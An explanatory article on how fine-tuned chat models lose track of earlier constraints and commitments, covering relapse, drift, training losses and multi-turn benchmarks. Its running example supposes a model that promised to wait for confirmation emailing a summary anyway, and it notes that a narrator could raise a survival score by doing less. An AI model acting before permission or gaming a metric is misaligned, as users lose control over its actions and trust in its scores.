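# Loss of conversational state and commitments in fine-tuned language models

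## What are conversational state and commitments, and how are chat models trained?

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to messages in a conversation. In a multi-turn conversation, which has several exchanges, later messages depend on earlier ones. For example, a user might set a word limit once and expect it to hold, correct a date, drop a request, or accept the model's offer to wait for approval. A model loses conversational state when its replies are no longer consistent with what earlier messages established.

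Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually to suit it to a task or a style. Finding out whether fine-tuning causes or worsens the loss of state requires comparing the fine-tuned model with its backbone, the model as it was before the training under study. A model that breaks a word limit in its tenth reply may have broken it just as often before fine-tuning. Most such comparisons use open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Researchers have mostly tested stronger models only as released.

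### An example conversation

Suppose a user is talking to a chat model that can send email. Each message, from either side, is a turn. In turn 1 the user pastes in the minutes of a residents' meeting and asks for a summary in bullet points, under 80 words, that ends with the phrase "Questions to Dana." In turn 2 the model writes the summary, which reports that the meeting approved a roof repair, and adds that it will not send the summary to the residents until the user confirms. In turn 3 the user tells the model to drop the bullets, and in turn 4 it rewrites the summary as a paragraph. Turns 5 and 6 are a digression about boiling eggs. In turn 7 the user asks for the final version of the summary, and in turn 8 the model replies.

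Turn 7 contains nothing about length, layout, the closing phrase or email, so everything the model needs to get turn 8 right is earlier in the conversation.

The conversational state is what currently holds at a given turn: facts, choices, constraints in force and constraints withdrawn. A constraint is a requirement on the model's replies, and it stays active until the user amends or withdraws it. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, a study that trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to follow changing instructions, write the state after turn $t$ as a pair $S_t = (A_t, R_t)$, where $A_t$ is the set of active constraints and $R_t$ the set of withdrawn ones. For the example, with the model's promise in a column of its own:

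| After turn | Active constraints $A_t$ | Withdrawn constraints $R_t$ | The model's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bullets; under 80 words; closing phrase | none | none |
| 2 | bullets; under 80 words; closing phrase | none | no sending before the user confirms |
| 3, and each turn from 4 to 8 | under 80 words; closing phrase | bullets | no sending before the user confirms |

A program can build the first two sets from a list of edits. In Varshney and Yadav's scheme, a user message can add a constraint, amend one, revoke one, digress or return to the task. An amendment moves the old version to the withdrawn set, so if the user cut the limit from 80 words to 60, "under 80" would move to $R_t$. Asking again for a withdrawn constraint restores it, and a digression changes neither set. Each constraint comes with a small program that checks it, for instance by counting words, so the scheme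 has an exact answer key without human annotators. The scheme therefore covers only requirements that such a program can check, which are mostly about format, and leaves out others such as a promise about email.

### Commitments

A commitment is anything that binds a speaker because of an earlier turn. The word limit the user set for the model and the promise the model made about sending are both commitments. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-part definition of a promise, in which an agent owes a creditor some action once a condition holds. Here the agent is the model, the creditor is the user, the action is sending the summary, and the condition is the user's confirmation.

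The promise in the example also forbids sending before the condition holds. A test that checks only whether the model eventually does the task can easily miss early action, so Wei and colleagues record this separately. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of 209 tasks in Chinese, also covers cases where the model should wait because a precondition is unmet. It recommends that models record known facts and pending conditions without yet producing anything executable.

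A promise can end without being kept if the agent is released from it. According to Wei and colleagues, only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the operator's policy, can release the agent. Rank makes no difference, so if the residents' conversation took place in a group channel, neither a neighbour nor the neighbour's boss could cancel the promise by writing "no need to send that after all". In a conversation between one user and one model, only the user is there to release the model.

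### Four failures

Turn 8 can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different checks.

If the new summary runs to 130 words, it breaks the limit that was still in force, so the model has forgotten an active constraint. "Forgotten" describes only the reply, because the information may still be present inside the model. Each such lapse lowers persistence, the share of active constraints that a reply satisfies.

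The summary could instead be short and end with the right phrase, but use bullets even though the user withdrew that requirement. Following a withdrawn constraint is called relapse. A list of active constraints cannot catch it, because a bulleted summary under 80 words violates nothing on that list, so the withdrawn set is needed to detect it. A reply can also match a withdrawn requirement by accident, so the relapse rate counts only constraints that replies rarely satisfy by chance.

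Third, the model might now write in the summary that the meeting rejected the roof repair. This would contradict its statement in turn 2, and a reader could see the contradiction by comparing the two turns.

In the last case, the model writes a flawless summary and then emails it to the residents, although it had promised to wait. It never denies making the promise, but acts as if it hadn't. This is drift, which means dropping an earlier commitment without openly contradicting it.

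Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, makes the line between contradiction and drift exact for scheduling, seating and logic puzzles. The test system keeps a ledger $L_t$ of the constraints accepted so far, and a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together) examines it after every turn. If the conditions in the ledger cannot all hold, the turn is a contradiction. If they can, but become impossible once the solver adds the model's latest answer $a_t$, the turn is drift:

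$$\text{SAT}(L_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{UNSAT}(L_t \cup \Phi(a_t))$$

Here SAT means that the conditions can hold together, UNSAT means that they cannot, and $\Phi(a_t)$ is the answer written as conditions. In Kawada's example, a scheduling tool confirms that Bob is not scheduled for Tuesday and later schedules him for Tuesday. The ledger still reads "not Tuesday" and is consistent, so a system that checks only its ledger misses the contradiction.

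The four labels overlap somewhat. A user-imposed constraint is a commitment, so a forgotten word limit is also a case of drift. Nearly all drift in Kawada's puzzles is of this kind. Kawada's "contradiction" is narrower than the everyday word, since it means a clash within the ledger, not between two sentences of prose.

### Where the ideas come from

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher C. L. Hamblin described a formal dialogue in which two players, White and Black, take turns asserting, questioning and retracting statements. Each player has a commitment set, often called a commitment store. Walton (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* that every move adds statements to the mover's set or removes them, and that a running record shows both sets after each move. Players are committed to what they assert, to the other player's assertions that they agree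 to, and to whatever clearly follows from either, whether or not they believe it.

Commitment is a convenient notion for machines because it describes the moves in a conversation. We can say that a model is committed to a word limit without deciding whether it has beliefs or intentions.

Hamblin's players could retract almost anything at any time. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe answer that rules should fix which retractions a dialogue permits and what follows from each one. Krabbe restates and extends this answer in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999). A retraction immediately removes the item from the speaker's commitment set, but it can also lead to other retractions. In one of Krabbe's cases, a speaker defends a forecast of good skating weather by citing a friend's report of an almanac, then gives up on the almanac. The friend's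 reliability no longer matters, because the argument it supported has been dropped. Similarly, if the user cancelled the residents' summary altogether, the word limit and the closing phrase would lapse without a separate instruction. Krabbe also observes that people frown on withdrawing a promise more than on most other retractions, as when a partner who has promised to be home at six for dinner guests calls to say it will be ten.

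Hamblin's scheme removes a retracted statement from the set, whereas Varshney and Yadav keep it and mark it as withdrawn. This lets a checker distinguish a layout the user never mentioned from one the user asked the model to stop using.

Engineers arrived at a similar structure while building booking systems. In dialogue state tracking, a program reads the conversation so far and fills in a form whose fields are called slots and whose contents are called values. *DiSTRICT* (2022) defines the state at turn $t$ as the set of slot and value pairs that the conversation up to $t$ supports. The possible slots come from a list fixed in advance. In an example from *Scalable Neural Dialogue State Tracking* (2019), a user asks for a moderately priced restaurant in the west of town, and the state becomes price range = moderate, area = west. If the user later asked for somewhere cheap, the price range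 would change to cheap.

This differs from the state a general chat model needs in two ways. The slots come from a fixed list, whereas a user of a chat model can impose any requirement that language can express. The pairs also represent the user's goal, according to the review *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), so the format has no natural place for the system's own promises.

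### What the model has to work with

A booking system of this type keeps its form in memory and updates it, but an ordinary chat model has no such form. The developer's software sends the model the conversation as text, the model produces a reply, and at the next turn the software sends the whole conversation again with the new messages at the end. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default. Both companies can also store the history on their own servers so that the developer need not resend it, but the stored history is still a transcript. The only thing in it that marks the bullets as withdrawn is the sentence in which the user withdrew them.

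The survey Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, puts this into one expression. The model produces its reply $r_t$ at turn $t$ with probability

$$\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $h_t$ is the history up to that point and $z_t$ is optional extra material such as retrieved documents, memory notes or a structured record of the task. In a plain chat $z_t$ is empty. A ledger or a list of active constraints is a $z_t$ that someone has built.

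The promise in turn 2 therefore reaches turn 8 only as words in $h_t$, and the model may not have written those words. Anthropic notes that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and researchers do this so that every model they test has the same promise in its conversation history.

History can also go missing before the model sees it. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text one request may hold, and software often shortens long conversations to fit or to save money. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) study what this shortening removes in *TPBench*. In their example, a user asks for a hotel in the east and later caps the price at 50 dollars, but the shortened text keeps only the hotel request and loses the cap. If the software deleted turn 3 of the residents' conversation, the bullets would return in turn 8 even if the model followed its input perfectly.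 Because the software around the model causes this failure, comparisons of training methods have to rule it out by giving every model the same full text.

### The chat template

Like every language model of its kind, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. The chat template turns a list of messages into one such sequence, using markers to show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. The usual roles are system (standing directions from the developer), user, and assistant (the model). Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the software can also add a marker at the end to open the assistant's next message. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering.

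Chat formats differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts an opening and a closing marker around each user message, while Zephyr-7B labels each speaker by role. Using the wrong markers drastically worsens performance. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) likewise reports that model families mark the same role with entirely different tokens, which come from the template each family saw in training.

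The markers that show who wrote each message also show who made a commitment. "I will not send it before you confirm" binds the model only if it appears in an assistant message. Fine-tuning with the wrong template can therefore damage multi-turn behaviour even when the training method itself is sound.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a huge corpus of text. The resulting base model can continue documents but doesn't reliably respond to users, so developers fine-tune it on conversations formatted with a chat template. Many experiments on conversational state then fine-tune a chat model a second time. Varshney and Yadav, for instance, use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their main model, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

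Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example replies. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. Each item has a prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$, where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero only when every probability is 1. For a three-token reply with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss would be 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02.

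In a multi-turn dataset, $x$ is the whole conversation up to the reply, here turns 1 to 7. In a dataset of single questions and answers, $x$ has no earlier turns.

The formula includes only good replies, so it has no term for a bad one, such as the bulleted version of turn 8. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of the right token lowers the combined probability of the alternatives, but the loss doesn't depend on which alternatives become less likely. A bad reply that closely resembles the good one can even become more likely. *ORPO* (2024) demonstrates this with OPT-350M, a small language model, fine-tuned on a dataset that pairs preferred replies with rejected ones. During ordinary SFT, the log-probabilities of both rose together, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the preferred ones.

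The final summary of the residents' meeting is such a case. The good and bad versions can share nearly all their words and differ in a few layout tokens. Removing every example with unwanted bullets from the training set stops reinforcing the mistake, but doesn't train the model to avoid it. Varshney and Yadav found that SFT can even increase relapse.

### Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation

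Reinforcement learning starts from replies that the model writes itself. A scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can come from a program, for example one that counts words and looks for bullets, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human choices between pairs of replies. In the common recipe that *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* sets out, training seeks the $\theta$ that makes this average as large as possible:

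$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r_\phi(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The average is over prompts $x$ and replies $y$ that the current model generates. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the model after SFT, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. Without that penalty, the model could learn to produce odd text that happens to score well. For conversations, the reward can also cover more than one reply. Li and colleagues write the objective as the expected sum of scores over all turns, so a good decision in turn 2 gets credit for its effects in turn 8.

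Preference optimisation is training that makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. Reinforcement learning with a reward model is one way to do it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, gets there without a separate reward model. The derivation begins from the fact that, for any reward $r$, the best policy $\pi^*$ under a price for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a known form. Solved for the reward, as in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it reads

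$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ plays the part of $\tau$ and $Z(x)$ is a normalising quantity that nobody can practically compute. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that people prefer one reply to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training put in place of $\pi^*$, the loss is

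$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\Big], \qquad d_k = \log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of such pairs with their prompts. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the DPO stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The quantity $d_k$, where $k$ is $w$ or $l$, is the reply's log-ratio, which is the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability before DPO.

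For the residents' conversation, $x$ is turns 1 to 7, $y_w$ is the summary as a paragraph and $y_l$ is the summary in bullets. At the start, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the paragraph's log-ratio is +2, so it is about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the bulleted version's is −3, so it is about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. The bulleted reply has its own term in the loss, and making that reply less likely lowers the loss.

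$\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes it as the balance between reward and closeness to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, so moving further could reduce the loss only slightly.

The loss depends on the gap between the log-ratios, not on their level. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the good summary is now less likely than it was before training. Some developers therefore add an SFT term for the preferred reply. Varshney and Yadav, who use $\beta = 0.1$, give that term a weight of 0.5.

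## How is the loss of state and commitments measured?

A model may score low in a long conversation because the task is hard in any form, the wording is unclear, the model lost track of an earlier turn, or a mistake in one of its own early replies misled it later. Researchers separate these causes by varying some conditions while holding others fixed, so we need to know what a test held fixed to interpret its scores.

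### One task, delivered at once or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, hold the task fixed and vary how the user delivers it. They start from an instruction that fits in one message, such as a school maths problem asking how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. They split the instruction into "shards", short messages that together carry the same information. The first shard gives the overall goal and each later one adds a detail. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn. It picks whichever shard fits the conversation and rewords it to sound natural. The model under test is not told that more information is coming.

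If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers early will give three hours and then have to change its answer to five. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has no shards left, so the model may get several attempts.

The main experiment has three conditions. In the full condition, the model receives the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it receives all the shards as bullet points in one message. In the sharded condition, it receives the shards over several turns. The concatenated condition checks whether splitting the instruction lost information, since that would lower scores there too. Scores fell only slightly, with models keeping 95.1% of their full-condition performance on average.

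Across 15 models and six tasks (code, database queries, software tool calls, maths, table captions, and summaries), average performance was about 90% when the whole instruction came at the start and 65% when it came in shards. Relative to each model's own score with the whole instruction, the drop averaged 39% over the tasks. This difference is the multi-turn gap. Even a short conversation can produce it. When Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse with just two.

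The multi-turn gap differs from a loss of conversational state. In a sharded conversation, the user never withdraws anything, the model makes no promises, and the early turns lack information the model needs. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess the missing details, propose a full solution too soon and then rely on it too heavily. A model could therefore have a large gap and still be able to retrieve every word the user wrote.

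### Aptitude and unreliability

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same conversation can go well once and badly the next time. Laban and colleagues ran every combination of model, instruction and condition ten times. If the scores from $N$ runs of one instruction are $S_1, \dots, S_N$, each between 0 and 100, they calculate

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A^{90} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U^{90}_{10} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

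Here $\bar{P}$ is the average performance. $A^{90}$ is the aptitude, an estimate of the model's performance on a good run. $U^{90}_{10}$ is the unreliability, the gap in performance between a good run and a bad one. All three are calculated for each instruction and then averaged over instructions.

Suppose a model solves a pass-or-fail problem in eight of ten runs. Its average score is 80, its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th percentile is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A model that solved the problem in only two of ten runs would have the same aptitude and unreliability, but an average of 20. For pass-or-fail tasks, aptitude and unreliability are therefore uninformative without the average.

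Aptitude was on average 16% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition, and unreliability was 112% higher. In sharded conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction scored about 50 points apart. Most of the multi-turn gap therefore comes from inconsistency, since the models could often still do the task on a good run.

GPT-4o remained unreliable in sharded conversations even at temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness by making the model, in principle, always pick the most probable token. Its unreliability fell to 2.8 points in the full condition but stayed at around 30 points in sharded conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. In practice, models still vary slightly at temperature 0, and a small difference in an early reply can change every later turn.

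### Restating earlier turns

Two further conditions show how much of the gap disappears when the user repeats things. In the recap condition, the user ends a sharded conversation with one more message that restates every shard. In the snowball condition, every user message repeats all the shards so far and adds a new one. Laban and colleagues tried both on four of the tasks, with these average scores:

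| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final message of the recap condition contains the same information as the single message of the concatenated condition, but GPT-4o scored 76.6 in the recap condition and 90.9 in the concatenated one. Restating everything closed only about half the gap, so finding facts scattered over earlier turns can't be the only difficulty. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, seems to keep hurting performance even after the recap. A recap is also hard to use in a real product, because the software doesn't know which turn will be the last.

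### When the user changes the request

In a sharded conversation, the user's goal stays the same and only becomes clearer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extends the method to goals that change. The user can reveal a new detail ("I am vegan"), revise an old one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking a table instead of finding a restaurant).

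When a user's goal changes during a conversation, grading would normally require a new answer key for each conversation. Tack and colleagues avoid this by building each conversation backwards. They take a problem from an existing single-message test and make it the user's goal at the final turn. They then invent earlier turns, which might introduce a wrong value for the user to correct later or a preliminary task that shares some details with the final one. Because each conversation ends at the original problem, the original answer key still applies.

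In seven-turn conversations with two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths problems, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research, and from 86% to 80% on software repair. The design also allows comparisons between conversations of equal length, where the number of turns cannot explain a difference in scores. In three-turn maths conversations, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user revealed two details, 97.0% when the user revised two, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice.

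GPT 5.1 dropped from 72% to 0% on software repair, but it often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, which partly explains the zero. The answer key also applies only to the last reply, so a wrong last reply could mean that the model used the old value or that it made an arithmetic mistake.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) covers a simpler kind of change, in which the user proposes a new requirement and then rejects it. This leaves the conversational state as it was, so a correct model should carry on as before. Models still made errors in tasks that involved tools, code, databases and mathematics. Mentioning a change could be enough to make a model act on it. Models also had trouble with requirements that the user had replaced. A test that only adds requirements would miss both failures.

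### Persistence, relapse and conversation success

Varshney and Yadav score each reply against the sets of active and withdrawn constraints, $A_t$ and $R_t$. For the reply $y_t$ at turn $t$:

$$\text{persistence}_t = \frac{\text{number of constraints in } A_t \text{ that } y_t \text{ satisfies}}{\text{number of constraints in } A_t}$$

$$\text{relapse}_t = \frac{\text{number of constraints in } R'_t \text{ that } y_t \text{ satisfies}}{\text{number of constraints in } R'_t}$$

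$R'_t$ is the part of $R_t$ that replies rarely satisfy by chance. A conversation succeeds only if, at every turn, the reply satisfies all active constraints and has no relapse.

Suppose that in the residents' conversation, the model's summary in turn 8 has 95 words, ends with "Questions to Dana." and uses bullets.

| Constraint | Status at turn 8 | Does the reply satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80 words | active | no |
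| Closing phrase | active | yes |
| Bullets | withdrawn | yes |

Persistence is 1/2, relapse is 1/1 and conversation success is 0. The model's promise about the email needs a separate check.

The average over constraints can look much better than the result for whole conversations. When Varshney and Yadav tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training on 240 conversations of four to eight turns, persistence was 0.79 and relapse 0.11, but only 27.5% of conversations succeeded. Persistence fell from 0.89 at the first turn to 0.65 at the eighth.

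### Allowing for chance

If a user bans the word "very" and later lifts the ban, the word's absence from a short reply doesn't show whether the model is still obeying the ban, because most short replies don't contain "very" anyway.

Varshney and Yadav estimate the chance rate, $p_0$, by giving the backbone the same writing tasks without constraints and counting how often its replies satisfy each constraint anyway. They include a type of constraint in the relapse measure only if its $p_0$ is at most 0.10. They therefore exclude the banned word, which has a rate of about 0.95, and keep the rule that asks for an exact number of bullets, which has a rate of 0.02. The example above assumes that the model rarely uses bullets in this kind of summary unless asked. If it used them in half its summaries without being asked, the bullets in turn 8 would be weak evidence of relapse.

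Amendments need a similar correction. When a limit drops from 80 words to 60, any reply that obeys the new limit also obeys the old one. Varshney and Yadav don't count such cases.

These exclusions make the relapse rate easier to interpret but incomplete. A model may well keep avoiding "very" because of the old ban, and the measure cannot detect this. Fine-tuning can also change a model's habits. A model that learned to put everything in bullets would appear to relapse more often, even if the old instruction had no influence on it. A comparison before and after training should therefore measure the chance rate for both versions.

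### Partly right and completely right

Other recent tests show the same difference between getting most things right and getting everything right. The tasks in *Hy-MultiTurn* run from 12 to 76 turns and cover six abilities: remembering an easily missed fact, carrying out many accumulated edits, combining the latest versions of several values, picking out objects by their attributes, not acting when a precondition is unmet, and working out what a vague "it" refers to. In one task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers for the home. A model that suggests lilies fails, because lilies are poisonous to cats.

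The designers wrote each task's answer and scoring items before adding irrelevant turns, then checked that the additions didn't change the answer. The task therefore stays the same as the conversation gets longer. Each task has between 3 and 176 scoring items. The "importance" score is the weighted share of items a reply gets right, while the "strict" score counts only replies that get every item right. In three of the six groups, one central mistake, such as recommending the lilies, reduces both scores to zero.

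GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations tested between May and July 2026, with an importance score of 77.2% and a strict score of 41.1%. All the models struggled to hold back when a precondition was unmet. Their importance scores in those cases ranged from 49.8% to 64.8%, and longer reasoning helped less than in other cases. These figures aren't estimates of how often models fail in everyday use, because the 209 tasks were chosen from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty.

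*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) measures success over a series of requests. In each of its 2,620 problems, a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-up requests. The model can ask for missing details and call outside services, whose responses the test reproduces or simulates. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, completed 69.6% of individual requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues.

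If the outcomes of a dialogue's three requests were independent, a success rate of 69.6% per request would give 0.696³, or about 34%, for whole dialogues. The actual rate is 39.8%, so failures tend to occur together in the same dialogues. Much of the drop from 69.6% to 39.8% comes from requiring all three requests to succeed, and would appear even in a model whose performance never declined during a conversation.

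All nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 74.7% on the first request, 65.4% on the second and 68.6% on the third. The decline could come from the conversation or from harder questions, because the follow-ups were different requests from the opening one and nobody gave the models the same follow-ups in a single message.

### Finding out whether the conversation is to blame

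*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tests models on paired versions of three tasks. The single-turn version, which serves as a control, states the request directly, while the multi-turn version places it inside a longer conversation. In the multi-turn version of one task, the user asks for answers of at most five sentences, chats about other things, and then asks a question that invites a long answer. GPT-4o kept to the limit in 96% of single-turn cases and 63% of multi-turn ones. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 93% to 24%.

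Ministral-8B, a small open model, kept to the limit in only 11% of the conversations, but it also did so in only 27% of the single-turn versions. Most of its failures therefore had nothing to do with the conversation, and the 11% alone would overstate its loss of state. The gap between single-turn and conversation scores also depends on the task. GPT-4o scored almost the same in both versions when it had to choose the right tool for a request (100% and 99%), but fell from 100% to 86% when it had to extract the final details of a restaurant booking.

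*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a control in the other direction, starting from conversations that went wrong. Its benchmark has 490 scenarios in five categories, and nine models passed between 42.86% and 59.59% of them. In one scenario, a bakery owner with two part-time employees gradually adds daily deliveries, catering, a staffed counter in a coffee shop and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to point out that the bakery can't manage all this.

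For the diagnostic, Chen and colleagues took cases that models consistently failed and retested them with all the user's facts and constraints and the final question in one prompt. This keeps the information the same but removes both the turns and the model's earlier replies. They did the same with cases that models had consistently passed, to see whether the new format itself caused failures. They used four models and an earlier version of the scenarios, with 64 failures in each category.

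| Category | What makes it difficult | Failures that passed as one prompt | Passes that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful constraints | Keeping track of updates among distractions | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Constraint collision | Combining constraints from different turns | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Preference override | A firm rule outweighs a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Scope creep | The project outgrows the user's means | 34.4% | 55.0% |
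| Goal shift | The user plans details before settling whether to go ahead | 1.6% | 13.6% |

In the first two categories, most failures disappeared when the model saw everything at once, which suggests that the conversation caused them. In goal shift, by contrast, only one of 64 failures became a pass, and only 3 of 22 passes remained passes. Models fail these cases even when they have all the information, so the failures shouldn't be counted as lost state. An overall pass rate combines both kinds of failure, so if fine-tuning lowered it, we wouldn't know whether the model had become worse at following conversations or worse at challenging a bad plan.

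### A narrator's own commitments

Most of these tests concern what the user said, but *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model stays consistent with its own statements. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns 100 film synopses into interactive stories. The model under test narrates, and another model plays a character. For example, if the narrator says that a door is locked, no character should walk through it three turns later without an explanation.

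The benchmark keeps a ledger of facts, which starts with the opening situation and grows as the narrator adds to the story. When something changes, the benchmark marks the old fact as no longer true but keeps it on record, much as the withdrawn set does for constraints. The benchmark also has fixed plot rules, such as "the betrayal occurs after the alliance is formed". After each reply, a separate model checks for conflicts with the ledger, breaches of the plot rules, and player actions that the narrator ignored. If a second check confirms a conflict, the story ends.

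GPT-5.2, the best of six models, had 42% of its stories free of conflicts after 20 turns. Conflicts with established facts were the most common problem, occurring in 40% to 68% of stories depending on the model. One conflict ends a story, so a small risk at each turn adds up. If that risk were constant, 42% survival after 20 turns would correspond to a conflict in only about 4% of replies.

A narrator can also achieve a higher survival rate by adding fewer events, because it then has fewer opportunities to contradict itself. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but covered only 9.9% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and covered 15.4%. Fine-tuning that made a model more cautious could therefore raise its survival rate without improving its memory for commitments.

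The simulated player deliberately tries to skip ahead or push against the limits of the story. To see how much this mattered, Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player. The average story length rose from 22 turns to 46, and the number of stories that ended without a conflict rose from 5 to 19 out of 100. Conflicts with established facts hardly changed, falling from 60% of stories to 56%, so GPT-4o-mini contradicts itself even when the player cooperates.

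### Checkers and judge models

Executable checkers, like the ones Varshney and Yadav use, return the same result every time and take almost no compute. But no simple program can decide whether a story contradicts itself or whether a model has properly warned the bakery owner. For these questions, researchers use a judge model, which is a language model given instructions for scoring.

Judge models often agree on which replies are better but differ in how strict they are. *Hy-MultiTurn* uses a checker for one of its six groups and the average of three judge models for the others. The judges agreed on 94.1% of items and ranked the 22 configurations in nearly the same order, but their average scores ranged from 59.0% to 63.8%. They differed most on whether a model had properly held back, where the most lenient judge scored 9.6 points above the strictest. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference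 between auditors of GPT-4o-mini's stories. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 26% of the stories for breaking a plot rule, while GPT-5.2 flagged 41%. A difference of a few points between two studies can therefore come entirely from the choice of judge.

Chen and colleagues use the judge model only to find the relevant evidence in the reply, such as whether the model named a particular risk. Ordinary code then applies the rules for passing. When they used different models to extract the evidence, the verdicts from any two matched in 92% to 96% of cases. Agreement with human reviewers was 88% to 90%. They also ran the judge 15 times on each candidate scenario and removed any scenario where the verdict changed. This makes the remaining scores more repeatable, but it removes cases that are hard to judge.

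A judge also needs to see enough of the conversation. In Gholami and colleagues' test, the judge agrees fairly well with human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.68), but it sees only the part of the dialogue that belongs to the current request. If the model correctly reuses a fact it looked up earlier, the judge may treat the fact as unsourced. This could penalise the behaviour the test is meant to reward, and nobody has worked out how much of the decline on follow-up requests it explains.

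### A supplied history or the model's own

A test that scores a late reply needs a conversation leading up to that reply. The test can supply a finished transcript, so that every model continues from the same text, which isolates the ability to use a given conversation. Alternatively, each model can write its own replies from the start, in which case the score also includes the effects of the model's earlier mistakes, as in real use.

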